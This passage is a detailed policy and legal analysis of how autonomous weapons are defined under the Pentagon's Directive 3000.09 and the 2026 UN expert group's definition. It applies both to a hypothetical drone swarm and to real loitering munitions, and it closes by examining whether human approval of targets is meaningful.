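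The flow chart in the U.S. Department of Defense's official copy of the directive exempts a weapon that is "only intended to be used" as semi-autonomous, but the directive also requires approval for weapons that have both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes. Under both rules, a weapon needs review if its autonomous mode is there for soldiers to use. The rules are harder to reconcile when the mode exists in the software but standing orders forbid its use. The exemption covers semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which "they are intended to function" autonomously, which suggests that a forbidden mode does not trigger review.

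The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need". Congress now requires the Pentagon to notify the congressional defense committees within 30 days of any waiver and to give the reason for it, a description of the weapon and how long the waiver should last.

It is hard to tell how the review works in practice. According to Human Rights Watch, a Pentagon spokesperson said in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to go through it. In 2022 Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, wrote in *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* that no part of the department had even tried to put a weapon through it. He took this as evidence of how demanding the review is, but it could equally mean that the exemptions covered everything the Pentagon wanted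 to build. After the 2023 rewrite, a spokesperson quoted in DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) declined to discuss the review of any particular weapon.

### The belief that a human must be in the loop

Many people think the directive requires a human in the loop, including some of the officers it applies to. In February 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, who worked on defences against drones, said that existing policy required a person "within the decision cycle at some point to authorize the engagement." Two months later General Mike Murray, the head of Army Futures Command, drew a similar line for lethal attacks on people, and the news site Breaking Defense reported it as official policy. CSIS's Allen replies that no such requirement appears in the directive or in any other Pentagon policy. (Murray called the line "well within our current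 policies", which could be true, since a general is free to be stricter than the rules.)

Pelini's mistake could have had practical consequences. His office was responsible for counter-drone technology, and human-supervised autonomous weapons that shoot down attacking drones can be exempt even from senior review.

*New US policy*, from the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, makes the same mistake when it says the 2012 directive required a human always to be "in-the-loop" for decisions about lethal force. The directive already allowed senior officials to approve lethal autonomous weapons, and it exempted supervised ones that defended bases and crewed platforms from that approval.

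The directive does require that weapons be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. According to the Congressional Research Service, this means people must be involved in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, but need not control it manually. The Service also quotes a 2018 US government paper that describes "appropriate" as a flexible term, with no one level of judgment that fits every context. A commander might meet this standard by studying an area, concluding that its only radars are military, and launching a Harpy-like weapon for one hour, even if no one approves any particular radar as a target.

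Human Rights Watch objects that neither version of the directive makes clear what level of judgment is appropriate or who decides. The senior review partly settles who decides, because the officials who carry it out must verify that a weapon allows appropriate judgment. But they do not publish their reasons, and they do not review exempt weapons.

### What changed between 2012 and 2023

The rewrite kept the basic structure of the U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), which already included the semi-autonomous exemption, the senior review and the standard of appropriate human judgment. The main differences for someone classifying a weapon are in the details.

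| | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose of testing | To "ensure" that weapons work as anticipated | To "provide sufficient confidence" that they do |
| Limits on an engagement | Time | Time, area and other relevant constraints |
| Lost or degraded communications | Semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms must not select new targets | No equivalent rule |
| Exemption for supervised defensive weapons | Covers bases and crewed platforms; excludes human targets | Covers uncrewed vehicles and vessels too; materiel targets only |
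| Changes to an approved weapon | Require new tests | Require new tests, and a new senior review if the differences are substantial |
| Waiver | Cannot remove the legal review | Has no stated exception for the legal review |

Some of these changes matter less than they seem. The 2012 ban on selecting humans under the defensive exemption is gone, but the phrase "materiel targets" has much the same effect. The waiver clause no longer says that the legal review cannot be waived, but a separate paragraph still requires the armed services to conduct legal reviews, and the waiver does not cover that paragraph. Neither version bans autonomous weapons that target people, but such weapons need senior approval or a waiver.

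In 2022, Allen asked whether every retraining of a machine-learning model would send a weapon back for senior review. Under the 2023 text, retraining requires another review only if it takes the weapon substantially outside what the officials approved.

Human Rights Watch is more troubled by the removal of several references to "control", a word that US diplomats had repeatedly opposed in international talks. A Pentagon official told campaigners that the word had raised questions about how control differed from judgment. The two do differ, because a commander can exercise judgment before launch and have no control afterwards. The deleted rule on lost communications covered the period after launch, when the brigade's swarm had problems.

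### The swarm before and after the tanks scatter

When the operators launch the drones, the swarm is semi-autonomous. The brigade's staff have picked out one formation of ten tanks, and the directive lists a particular formation of enemy tanks as an example of a specific target group. The drones may divide the tanks among themselves and time their dives, since the directive allows semi-autonomous weapons to prioritize selected targets and decide when to fire. The directive also requires an operator, defined as someone who operates the weapon, to have selected the group. Here the staff chose the tanks and the commander approved the attack, but presumably the operators adopt that choice when they launch.

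Once the tanks scatter, the drones' classification depends on what the brigade selected. If it selected ten particular tanks, drones that hunt only for those ten remain semi-autonomous, because each is still the same tank after it drives into a wood. But the drones must be able to distinguish those ten from any other tanks, which a target profile that fits tanks in general doesn't allow. They could do so if, for instance, an aircraft had tracked each one continuously.

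The brigade may instead have selected a formation, which was a group only because the tanks were moving together. In that case the group no longer exists, so drones that go looking for tanks are now picking targets from a general class, which makes them autonomous.

A lawyer for the brigade might argue that "any tank inside the search area" is a discrete group because the area has edges. The directive excludes general classes, but it does not address a general class inside a boundary. Tan thinks the search would arguably break the chain of human judgment behind the original selection, even within a bounded area. That reading is sensible, but the directive's wording does not settle the matter. The definition also sets no limit on how long a selection lasts, so twenty minutes might be too long or might not matter.

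The directive requires a weapon to stop or get more input from an operator if it cannot complete an engagement in line with its commander's and operators' intentions. How much this safeguard helps depends on what those intentions were. A commander who wanted to hit the tanks only while they were together on an open road should expect the drones to stop, but one who wanted the tanks destroyed wherever they went could say that the search was intended.

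Who set the drones to search also matters. If the developers built the search in as a normal function, the weapon had an intended autonomous mode and probably needed senior review before anyone fielded it. If someone in the brigade added the setting, the weapon may have been semi-autonomous when the Pentagon approved it and autonomous when the brigade used it. The directive forbids such a change without specific approval and makes combatant commanders, the senior officers in charge of US forces in a region or function, responsible for preventing it. If nobody intended the search and a software fault caused it, the swarm still fits the semi-autonomous definition, which depends on intention.

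The 2012 rule would have given a clearer answer if the drones had lost their radio link. It required a design that would then prevent them from selecting any target that an authorized operator had not already selected. The lawyer could still argue about which tanks the operator had selected, but not that losing contact gave the drones more freedom to choose targets.

The farm vehicle was not part of the formation under any reading. If nobody meant to attack it, destroying it was an "unintended engagement", the directive's term for force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target. That is true whether the swarm was autonomous or semi-autonomous. The classification does affect whether three senior officials should have examined the weapon, including its risks to things other than tanks, before the brigade received it.

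### Testing capability against permitted use

The classification of real weapons depends greatly on the difference between what a weapon can do and what its users allow it to do. Except for the Altius, the examples here are foreign weapons. The directive does not govern them, but its definitions can still be applied to them.

The Harpy is the easiest case because its use matches its capability. Allen reports that its manufacturer, Israel Aerospace Industries, openly acknowledges it is an autonomous weapon. In autonomous mode, it can search for up to nine hours. An American version of the Harpy would need senior review because it is neither defensive nor operator-supervised.

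Anduril's Altius 600 and 700 drones are harder to classify. According to Just Security, they can recognise and track targets and coordinate attacks as a group, and Anduril has marketed them as having an operator "on the loop". That would make them operator-supervised autonomous weapons. But in a 2023 interview Anduril's chief executive said an operator must make the final decision to engage or abort, which would make them semi-autonomous. Both descriptions could be accurate if the first refers to what the drones can do and the second to how people use them. In that case, the Altius would meet the directive's definition of autonomy but would probably be exempt from senior review as a semi-autonomous weapon.

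The drones in Operation Spiderweb had several autonomous functions, but operators selected the final target groups. The directive lists most of the other functions that Just Security describes, such as prioritizing targets and finishing the attack after losing the pilot's signal, among those a semi-autonomous weapon may have. The drones therefore look semi-autonomous, though it is unclear whether the target groups were specific enough. An operator who marked a row of parked aircraft would have selected a specific group, but one who marked a whole airfield might not have.

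A 2021 United Nations report described the use of the Kargu-2, a Turkish attack drone, against supply convoys and retreating fighters in Libya, without a data link between the operator and the munition. Some analysts concluded that the drone had acted fully autonomously. Its manufacturer, STM, disputes that and says a human operator carries out its precision strikes. The missing data link does not settle the dispute, because an operator might have selected a convoy before the link was cut, which would make the drone semi-autonomous, or the drone might have found the convoy by itself.

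Russia's V2U would be autonomous under the directive if it can select and engage targets without an operator, as Ukrainian intelligence says. In CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande also call it fully autonomous, but they say in the same passage that no one has fielded "true end-to-end edge autonomy". Both statements can be true if end-to-end autonomy means more than selecting and engaging targets. Bondar and Mande want a system that takes a goal, plans its own route, navigates without GPS and chooses how to strike, none of which the directive requires. Public evidence about what the V2U does is thin, and much of it comes from Ukraine, the country it is used to attack.

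Under the directive, a weapon's capability is enough to make it autonomous, while its intended use mostly decides whether it needs senior review. Tan concludes that a weapon is autonomous partly because someone chooses to let it act alone, which describes well how armies use these weapons but blurs the two decisions. Because the directive separates them, the Pentagon can buy a drone with autonomous abilities and keep it on the easier approval path by requiring an operator to select the targets. Outsiders cannot check for this restriction by inspecting the drone, because it may exist only in orders and training.

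### Pressure to change the directive in 2026

Trump's order came a few months after a dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic over the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required yearly reviews after that. It calls for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" of AI, but it also requires that the AI national security agencies adopt be controllable. It defines this as "the ability to monitor the operation and outcomes of a system" and to correct it when necessary. That definition would be hard to meet for an AI-guided weapon that, like the Harpy, nobody could monitor or recall. A directive consistent with the memorandum might therefore have to allow faster deployment of some weapons and set stricter rules for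 others.

A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned in a letter to the defense secretary that rushing the revision to meet the deadline could lead to attacks on friendly forces and civilians. He also warned that an enemy might trick a poorly tested American weapon into harming people in an allied country, so that the ally would restrict or end US access to its bases.

The Pentagon must notify the defence committees within 30 days of changing the directive, according to the Congressional Research Service, but the notice need not be public. The department is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command and wants it partly operational by October 2027. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, lists deadlines for choosing a commander, creating career fields in robotics and consulting Congress, but none for revising the directive.

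Bondar and Mande want the update to change the definition of an autonomous weapon system. Their definition would include any "agent" that can select and engage targets once activated, whether it is inside a munition or is software that commands one. They argue that software increasingly combines sensor data, assigns targets and directs many drones at once, while people still picture autonomy as something inside the drone.

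Their argument exposes a gap in the directive. Suppose a program running at headquarters selects a tank and orders a drone to destroy it without any person's approval. The drone is not semi-autonomous, because no operator selected the tank. Taken alone, it is not clearly autonomous either, because it attacks only the targets the program assigns. Together, the program and drone can select and engage a target, so they should count as one autonomous weapon system. But the directive excludes systems that are not weapon systems, and a developer might argue that the program is only command software.

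But the CSIS paper would also extend the directive to any agent in the military "whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction", which is more than closing this gap requires. Software that schedules fuel deliveries to an airbase could meet that description. The narrower definition, which covers only systems that select and engage targets, closes the gap without subjecting the fuel software to a weapons review.

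Tan would keep the existing definitions and have the Pentagon explain how they apply to current weapons, how specific a target group must be, and how to treat cases like the scattered formation. The Pentagon would also decide how to classify AI agents that plan and carry out several steps of an attack. Clarification would help the brigade more than a new definition of autonomy would, because the brigade's difficulty is with the words "specific target group". It alone would not bring headquarters software under the directive, so the two proposals are compatible.

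### The Senate bill's "or"

Congress could also write the definitions into law. Senator Adam Schiff introduced S. 4697, the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, on 8 June, and the Senate referred it to the Armed Services Committee. Much of the bill copies the directive, but it defines an autonomous weapon system as one that can "identify, select, or engage targets" without further human intervention. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports on separate provisions in the Senate's draft defence bill.

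The word "or" makes the bill's definition much broader. If a pilot selects an enemy ship and fires a missile that uses AI to distinguish the ship from decoys, the missile is semi-autonomous under the directive because the pilot selected the target, but autonomous under the bill because it engages the ship without further help. An armed drone that only identifies possible targets and waits for an operator to choose one would also be autonomous under the bill, since identifying is enough.

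The missile also meets the bill's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon, which is nearly the same as the directive's. But the bill keeps the exemption from senior review only for semi-autonomous weapons "without capability to function as an autonomous weapon system", and a weapon that can identify or engage a target by itself has that capability. Nearly every AI-guided missile would therefore lose the exemption. Older missiles that home in without AI would not need the review, because the bill requires it only for weapons that use AI to help choose or engage targets.

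The drafters may not have intended this. The bill's next sentence includes supervised weapons that can "select and engage" targets, using "and" to join the two functions. The list of functions that a semi-autonomous weapon may perform also includes identifying potential targets. Pentagon lawyers could use either passage to argue for a narrower reading, but the main definition would count against that reading.

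The bill would also restore a version of the 2012 rule on lost communications and extend it to autonomous weapons. If an uncrewed platform lost its communications link, its weapon could not select and engage targets that an operator had not already selected. But the bill lists "general classes or specific types of targets" among the things an operator might have selected, so the brigade could argue that its operators had selected tanks as a class. The directive's definition of a specific target group was supposed to prevent that argument.

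Changing the main definition to "select and engage" would make the pilot's missile exempt again as a semi-autonomous weapon. The bill would still differ from the directive by basing the exemption on what a weapon can do instead of how it is meant to be used. So if the Altius can do what Anduril's marketing describes, it would need senior review even with an operator approving every attack.

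## Classifying a weapon under the definitions used in UN talks

Unlike the Pentagon's directive, the definition that the GGE adopted on 4 September 2026 has the agreement of 128 states, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). Paragraph 25 of the group's report, as quoted by EJIL: Talk!, defines a lethal autonomous weapon system as "a combination of one or more weapons and ...". The combination must be "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" both "in a way that results in loss of life" and "without intervention by a human being operating the system".

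The chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, called this "a working characterization" shortly before the group adopted it, according to a United Nations transcript. Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that the paragraph is descriptive and that the report creates no new legal obligations. Classifying a weapon under paragraph 25 is therefore a way to predict whether a future agreement would cover it, and does not settle whether an army may use it today. (The UN makes these transcripts with speech-recognition software and does not treat them as official records, so the exact words of the chair and delegates are uncertain.)

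### Weapons and components operating together

The required link between a weapon and its other parts changed over the course of the chair's drafts. The November 2024 draft required them to form an "integrated combination". The GGE on LAWS's *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025) required the combination to be "functionally integrated". The adopted version only requires the parts to operate together.

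In EJIL: Talk!, Sari illustrates the difference with a military weather station that sends data to a missile battery. The battery can fire without the data, so the station is not functionally integrated with it, although the two could be said to operate together. In den Bosch told delegates that the new wording meant the same as the old but avoided terms they understood in different ways. Sari doubts that the meaning is the same. In a large network, one sensor might find a target today and another tomorrow, with different software checking the result each time, so nobody could say in advance which components make up the weapon system.

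Israel's delegate welcomed the same change because "functionally integrated" had seemed ambiguous and potentially too broad, according to the 1 September transcript of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). South Africa's delegate liked the new wording because it covers systems that work as part of a larger set. The two delegates may have expected the same wording to have different effects.

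The looser wording helps with a case that the directive might miss, in which a headquarters program picks a tank and sends a drone to destroy it. Because the program and the drone operate together, they form one system under paragraph 25, even if nobody designed them for each other. But the definition may include too much. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the law of war, requires its parties to review whether new weapons are lawful. Sari points out that sensors and software that are not weapons might need this review merely because they could contribute to an autonomous attack.

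SIPRI concluded that an earlier draft would not cover decision-support systems, which recommend targets to a person. The adopted wording should not cover them either, as long as the attack cannot go ahead without that person. But if someone can switch off the approval step, the software and the weapon together may be able to attack without it.

### What a system is capable of

In den Bosch said that the words "is capable of" govern everything after them in the definition. A system's class does not depend on its primary function or the purpose it was designed for. He noted that the group had considered proposals framed in those terms but had not adopted them.

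The wording was in doubt until the last week. On 31 August the chair circulated separate suggestions on paragraph 25, which UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists among the session's documents. In this version, components operated together "to identify, select and engage" a target. Britain asked him to restore "can", and Germany, Japan, Norway, Canada, Belgium and South Africa supported the word. Israel preferred "to", which its delegate thought linked the components more clearly to those functions. "To" would have made it easier for a government to argue from a weapon's purpose, for instance by saying that the parts of a ship's defences work together to stop missiles and that their ability to shoot down a crewed aircraft is incidental.

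The opening definition in paragraph 25 would cover Aegis when its crew only supervises, because the system can then fire at aircraft as well as missiles without the crew's approval. Unlike the directive, the definition has no exemption for defensive systems, although a future agreement could still set less strict rules for them.

A capability test is harder to apply to software than to a gun. Two otherwise identical drones may differ only in whether the owner has unlocked the function that searches for targets. The locked drone presumably has the capability if a soldier can unlock the function in the field, but lacks it if someone would first have to write the code. A paid upgrade that the manufacturer could send overnight falls between those cases, and the chair's explanation does not settle whether a drone awaiting one has the capability.

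### "Identify", "lethal" and "operator"

The verb "identify" was removed from the drafts and restored by December 2025. *Make It or Break It* (Varella, 2025) describes delegations arguing over it, and over "lethal", at the September 2025 session. The chair rewrote that part of the text on 3 September and again the next day, according to *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (Reaching Critical Will, 2025). *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (Acheson, 2026) reports the chair's account of the verb's return.

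Adding "identify" makes the definition narrower, because "and" joins the three verbs and a system must be capable of all of them. (The Senate bill uses "or", so adding a verb there makes the definition broader.) The extra verb might exclude a pressure-activated landmine, which engages whoever steps on it and arguably selects that person, though it would be odd to say that it identifies anyone. A Harpy, which is a loitering munition, compares a radar's signal with a stored profile, and that is identification in the engineering sense. "Identify" therefore gives states a reason to leave out ordinary mines, which already have their own treaties, while still covering loitering munitions.

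Delegations disagreed more openly about whether the definition should require lethality. In the December 2025 draft, a system only had to engage a target, and a subparagraph made clear that a system was not excluded because it was used only to injure people or damage objects. The chair's proposal of 31 August added "with lethal force". Israel and Greece supported the addition. Belgium objected that it could exclude cyber weapons and less-than-lethal weapons, and Denmark pointed out that the rules on means and methods of warfare contain no lethality criterion. Switzerland suggested just "force". The group ended up with "in a way that results in loss of life".

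A weapon can satisfy that phrase without killing anyone, as long as it is able to kill. The chair stated that capability governs the whole definition, expressly including the manner of engagement. A Harpy is covered even if it destroys an empty radar, since it could destroy one with a crew inside. A device that can only jam radio signals is probably not covered, unless the jamming itself can kill someone.

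The term for the person who might intervene also changed. Earlier drafts used human "user", and the December 2025 draft used "human operator". Sari (2026), a working paper on how autonomous weapons select targets, quotes a version with "a human operating the system", and the final text has "human being". SIPRI's "user" includes commanders, but the adopted wording points to whoever is working the weapon. A commander's careful decision to launch a Harpy therefore does not count as an intervention that would take the weapon outside the definition.

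The December draft also specified that the operator did not intervene "in the execution of these tasks", meaning identifying, selecting and engaging. The adopted definition lacks those words, but it is still about a capability to perform those three tasks without intervention. A government might argue that a pilot who steers a drone to the battlefield has intervened, even if the drone then finds and attacks a target by itself, but that argument would be weak because steering is not one of the three tasks.

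### Targets that people chose themselves

Under the capability test alone, a missile that could find its own targets would count as autonomous even if a pilot had chosen the ship it was about to hit. A subparagraph addresses this by excluding systems in some cases where people determined the target. The exclusion covers a "specific group of targets" as well as a single target, and delegates asked what that phrase meant.

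On the last day, In den Bosch recorded that a specific group is one that "the personnel planning, deciding upon, or carrying out the attack have themselves determined", such as a particular formation. A category or class within which the system determines what to attack does not qualify, so a weapon sent after such a class is still a lethal autonomous weapon system. The word "specific" was one of the chair's August suggestions, and a delegate at the United Nations meeting of 31 August thought it might make the text more precise. The resulting definition is close to the Pentagon's "specific target group", and the two use similar examples.

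This exclusion fits awkwardly with the capability test. A brigade's staff might pick out a convoy for a drone on Monday and send the same drone to look for convoys on Tuesday. Its capabilities haven't changed, but if the exclusion applies attack by attack, the definition covers it only on Tuesday. That could work for a rule about how commanders use weapons, but it is much less help to an official deciding whether to test or buy the drone. The official would do better to assume that the drone is covered, since somebody will eventually want to use it to look for targets.

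Delegates also disagreed about whether choosing the target was enough human control to exclude a system from the definition. The chair's proposal would have excluded a system only if people determined both the target and "the moment of engagement". Israel wanted to delete the second condition, arguing that a person who has chosen the target has already made the critical judgment. The United States preferred the wording "timing of attack", and Britain preferred "circumstances". Singapore replied that nobody can determine circumstances, which include sudden changes in the weather and the enemy's actions, and proposed that people should take the anticipated circumstances into account.

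China's delegate objected that weapons which can be activated passively have existed since the First World War, and that an operator cannot know in advance exactly when one will go off. If people had to fix the moment as well as the target, many weapons that China considers non-autonomous would count as autonomous. The concern is reasonable, but it applies only to weapons for which people have chosen a specific target. A minefield that any passing ship can set off, for example, would not qualify for the exclusion anyway.

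The chair was still working on the paragraph on 3 September and asked delegations not to touch it, according to that day's UN transcript. In the understandings he recorded the next day, he explained who must determine the group but did not mention when they must do so or what else they must foresee.

### The swarm under paragraph 25

When the operators launch the drones in the story of the scattered formation, the swarm is outside the GGE's definition because the brigade's staff have determined a particular formation, which is the chair's example. The directive requires an operator to have selected the targets, whereas under the GGE's definition it is enough that people who planned or decided upon the attack selected them. The swarm remains outside the definition even though the drones divide the ten tanks among themselves. CNAS (2021) describes guided munitions that already work in a similar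 way. A carrier releases smaller munitions over a concentrated group of targets selected by people, and each smaller munition then picks one target from the group.

Those munitions attack a group that is still together. Twenty minutes after the tanks scatter, the drones are searching the countryside with a target profile that fits any tank. They are now selecting targets within a class, which puts them inside the definition. A lawyer for the brigade could argue, as under the directive, that "any tank inside the search area" is a bounded group. That argument is weaker here because the chair's test is whether people determined the targets themselves or left the system to determine them within a category, and setting a search area does not identify the tanks in it.

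It also makes no difference whether the developers built in the search or someone in the brigade added it. Even a software fault might not help the brigade as it would under the directive, because the GGE's definition does not depend on what anyone intended. A malfunction does not seem to be a capability when a drone swerves into a barn, but it might be when a drone carries out a complete search and attack, because its software must have been able to do both.

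In the hardest version, an aircraft has tracked all ten tanks and the drones hunt only for those. Under the directive, the swarm would remain semi-autonomous. An account that Norway's delegate gave on 1 September suggests the opposite. In that account, the exclusion covers one highly individualized target, such as a vehicle with a known licence plate, or one group whose members share an identity because they are together in space and time, such as "that convoy of enemy tanks moving down that road". Three enemy combatants in different parts of the battlefield would not count as a group, even if the operator had chosen each of them.

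If Norway is right, the ten tanks stopped being a specific group when they left the road, and the swarm became a lethal autonomous weapon system even though it was pursuing only tanks that people had picked. This is hard to reconcile with the purpose of the exclusion, since the swarm would choose only the order of attack. The chair's later explanation requires that people determined the grouping, but not that its members stay together, so on balance the ten tanks should still count as a specific group. However, he illustrated the phrase with a formation and gave no example of one that had broken up.

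Norway's reading has a practical advantage. People can usually see when a convoy has dispersed, whereas an outsider may never learn whether the drones could tell those ten tanks from others. The farm vehicle shows why that ability matters. If the drones were supposed to hunt only the original ten tanks and one drone hit a tractor, the tracking failed.

The driver's death does not affect the classification. The swarm was equally capable of killing someone if it had hit only an empty vehicle.

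### Wider and narrower definitions

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) uses a wider definition than the GGE. For a meeting of experts in 2014, the ICRC defined autonomous weapon systems as "weapons that can independently select and attack targets". More recently, it has described them as weapons that select and apply force to targets without human intervention. The weapons do not have to be lethal, and the ICRC regards mines as rudimentary examples. The definition excludes remotely piloted drones whose pilots choose each target, and software that only recommends targets.

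The ICRC can use such a wide definition because it wants to prohibit only some of the weapons it covers and restrict the others, which Switzerland's delegate called the "two-tier approach". Deciding that a weapon meets the definition therefore doesn't settle what an army may do with it. On 28 August, three days before the final session opened, the ICRC presented a working paper on the elements of a legally binding instrument (ICRC, 2026).

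China went to the other extreme in 2018. Its working paper for the GGE gave lethal autonomous weapons five basic characteristics:

- they carry enough force to kill
- no human intervenes or has control at any point in the task
- nobody can stop them once they have started
- they kill and maim regardless of conditions and targets
- they learn from their surroundings and expand their abilities beyond what people expected.

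Almost nothing meets all five conditions. A Harpy is lethal and nobody can recall it, but it looks specifically for radars and does not expand its own abilities. An ordinary landmine arguably meets the first four conditions but not the last. It is hard to see why an army would want a weapon that met all five, since the army could not keep it from killing friendly soldiers. In the same month as the working paper, China said it supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, and made clear that the ban would not cover developing them. Under a definition this narrow, such a ban would have restricted China very little.

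In 2022 China instead used the five characteristics to identify unacceptable weapons. It distinguished these from acceptable autonomous weapons, which remain under human control and which people can suspend at any time. China thus accepted that a weapon can be autonomous even if people can stop it. It has since joined the consensus on paragraph 25, whose opening definition requires neither indiscriminate killing nor learning. Joining did not commit China to restricting every weapon the paragraph covers, and it could bring back the distinction when states discuss which ones to prohibit.

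Russia has defined a lethal autonomous weapon system in its GGE papers as an unmanned technical means, other than ordnance, intended to carry out combat and support missions without any involvement of an operator. "Ordnance" includes munitions, so the definition could exclude the Harpy and other drones that destroy themselves in the attack. It might also exclude Russia's own loitering munition, the V2U. One could also argue that a supervisor who can press a stop button is involved, which would put a supervised system outside the definition. The definition also depends on what a system is intended for, a kind of test that the GGE did not adopt.

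Britain's former definition, from its military doctrine, required a system both to understand higher-level intent and to work out how to bring about a desired state. In April 2018 the House of Lords committee on artificial intelligence called this "clearly out of step" with the definitions most other governments used. The committee argued that the definition limited Britain's ability to participate meaningfully in international debates, and recommended bringing it into line. The government replied that the Ministry of Defence had no plans to change it.

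By 2023 the government had no official definition. A second Lords committee, on AI in weapon systems, asked it to adopt one that it could use in practice. The government refused in its reply of February 2024, saying that people in the debate tended to treat any official definition as the starting point for a new ban, which it considered a threat to British defence interests. The government was unusually frank about what a state may gain by leaving a word undefined. Two and a half years later, British delegates were among those insisting on "can" in paragraph 25, which widens the definition.

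The table compares these definitions. The entries are judgements, and the last row describes an invented vehicle.

| Weapon | GGE (2026) | ICRC | China (2018) | Russia | Britain (former) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary landmine | Probably not, because it does not identify targets | Yes | No, because it does not learn | No, because it is ordnance | No |
| Harpy | Yes | Yes | No | Probably not, if it counts as ordnance | No |
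| Aegis, when its crew only supervises | Yes | Yes | No, because the crew can stop it | Probably not, because it is on a crewed ship | No |
| Uncrewed vehicle that patrols and shoots people by itself, and that its owners can switch off | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, if an operator has no involvement | Only if it understands higher-level intent |

The Chinese and British definitions exclude all or nearly all of these weapons, but for different reasons. China's required a machine so uncontrollable that no competent army would field it, while Britain's required one more capable than any in service at the time. Britain's threshold seems easier to reach now that language models can take an order in ordinary words and break it into steps. A swarm directed by such a model might meet the old British definition, depending on what counts as understanding.

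Excluding a weapon from a definition does not make its use lawful. Russia's delegate told a preparatory meeting in September 2026 that the existing law of war applies fully to weapons that use AI, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. A narrow definition would exempt more weapons from any additional rules, but the same delegate saw no convincing argument for adding rules at all.

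### The Review Conference of November 2026

The GGE recommended that the CCW's Seventh Review Conference endorse the elements in its report, including paragraph 25, and decide by consensus how the group should continue its work. At the preparatory meeting, Austria's delegate wanted the elements to become the basis for negotiating a protocol, a binding addition to the CCW, and warned that another mandate only to deliberate would not resolve the remaining disputes. Russia wanted the GGE to remain a forum for discussion. Britain and China both supported a new mandate by consensus without calling for a binding one.

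Midway through the conference, 98 states supported a legally binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. That is about three quarters of the number of parties to the CCW, but the parties decide by consensus, so a majority is not enough. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the failure to agree on treaty negotiations to opposition from the United States and Russia. Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026) also reports that the parties agreed on little.

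On 20 November the conference gave the expert group two more years, until 2028, to develop an instrument. It did not authorise negotiations on a new protocol, and left the group to recommend whether the text should be legally binding, according to the Japanese news report *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (日本時事新聞, 2026). The group now has a document to produce, which is more than the forum for discussion Russia favoured but less than the commitment Austria wanted.

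Paragraph 25 could set the scope of a treaty or of a non-binding political declaration. The choice may affect the wording, because a government that would accept a wide definition in a declaration has more reason to contest "capable of" if the same words would restrict its own weapons. Türkiye has stated on record that the group's work should not be a step towards a binding instrument, and that the characterization leaves room for future understandings.

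## Checking whether the person who approves is really deciding

A weapon that cannot attack without a person's approval usually falls outside the definitions of an autonomous weapon. Suppose the drones in the story of the scattered formation had worked that way. One of them finds the farm vehicle, and an operator sees a box labelled "tank" on a screen, with two buttons below it. The operator presses "approve" and the driver dies. The swarm would be semi-autonomous under the Pentagon's directive and should fall outside the GGE's definition, regardless of what the operator knew about the vehicle or how long the box was on the screen.

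Software at headquarters that only recommends targets is in the same position, unless governments accept the CSIS proposal to count targeting software as a weapon. The approval therefore matters a great deal, and it can range from a careful judgement to a reflex.

### Five things to check

The time an operator spends on each target is the easiest thing to measure. Eight seconds may be enough to notice that a vehicle has no gun, but far too little to work out whether a man named in a file belongs to an armed group. The length of the queue matters as much as any rule about time per target. An operator who must spend five minutes on every target can handle twelve an hour, so if sixty arrive each hour, the army needs five operators to follow the rule.

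The operator also needs the right information. The directive requires an interface that is "readily understandable to trained operators" and gives feedback on the system's status, according to the annotated text in *NOTEWORTHY* (Scharre, 2023). An operator could have such an interface and still not know why the software mistook a tractor for a tank. Another clause requires technology and data sources that "relevant personnel" can audit and explain, but those people might be engineers who aren't present when the operator decides. In the tractor case, a clear picture and a note that the software sometimes confuses tractors with tanks would have been more useful than a confidence score.

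An operator needs more than a reject button to be able to refuse. In some units, a refusal might only send the target to another approver, or require the operator to write a justification that an approval doesn't need. It also matters what happens if the operator does nothing. An operator with no practical way to refuse may still get the blame, and some writers call a person in this position a "moral crumple zone".

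The rate at which operators refuse recommendations is hard to interpret on its own. Suppose software recommends 100 targets and 10 are wrong. If the operators refuse only 2, at least 8 of the 98 they approve are wrong, even if both refusals were correct. If they refuse 10 at random, the refusal rate matches the software's error rate, but on average they catch only one of the mistakes. An army would learn more by planting recommendations it knows to be wrong, in exercises where no weapon can fire, and counting how many of those the operators refuse and how many correct ones they refuse.

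A low refusal rate may be reasonable if the software is nearly always right, but such software can also make people less careful. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review of research on automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine more than its accuracy warrants. People made more errors from this bias when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

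Finally, the approver needs some evidence that does not come from the software. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* argues that an approver should understand how a model identified a target and corroborate the target with other intelligence. If the software is wrong about 10 targets in 100, a reviewer who catches 8 of the mistakes by checking a separate source leaves 2, while one who sees only the software's summary may miss nearly all 10. In the brigade's case, a live picture from a second drone would help, but less if the same software had labelled it.

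### The older scales of automation
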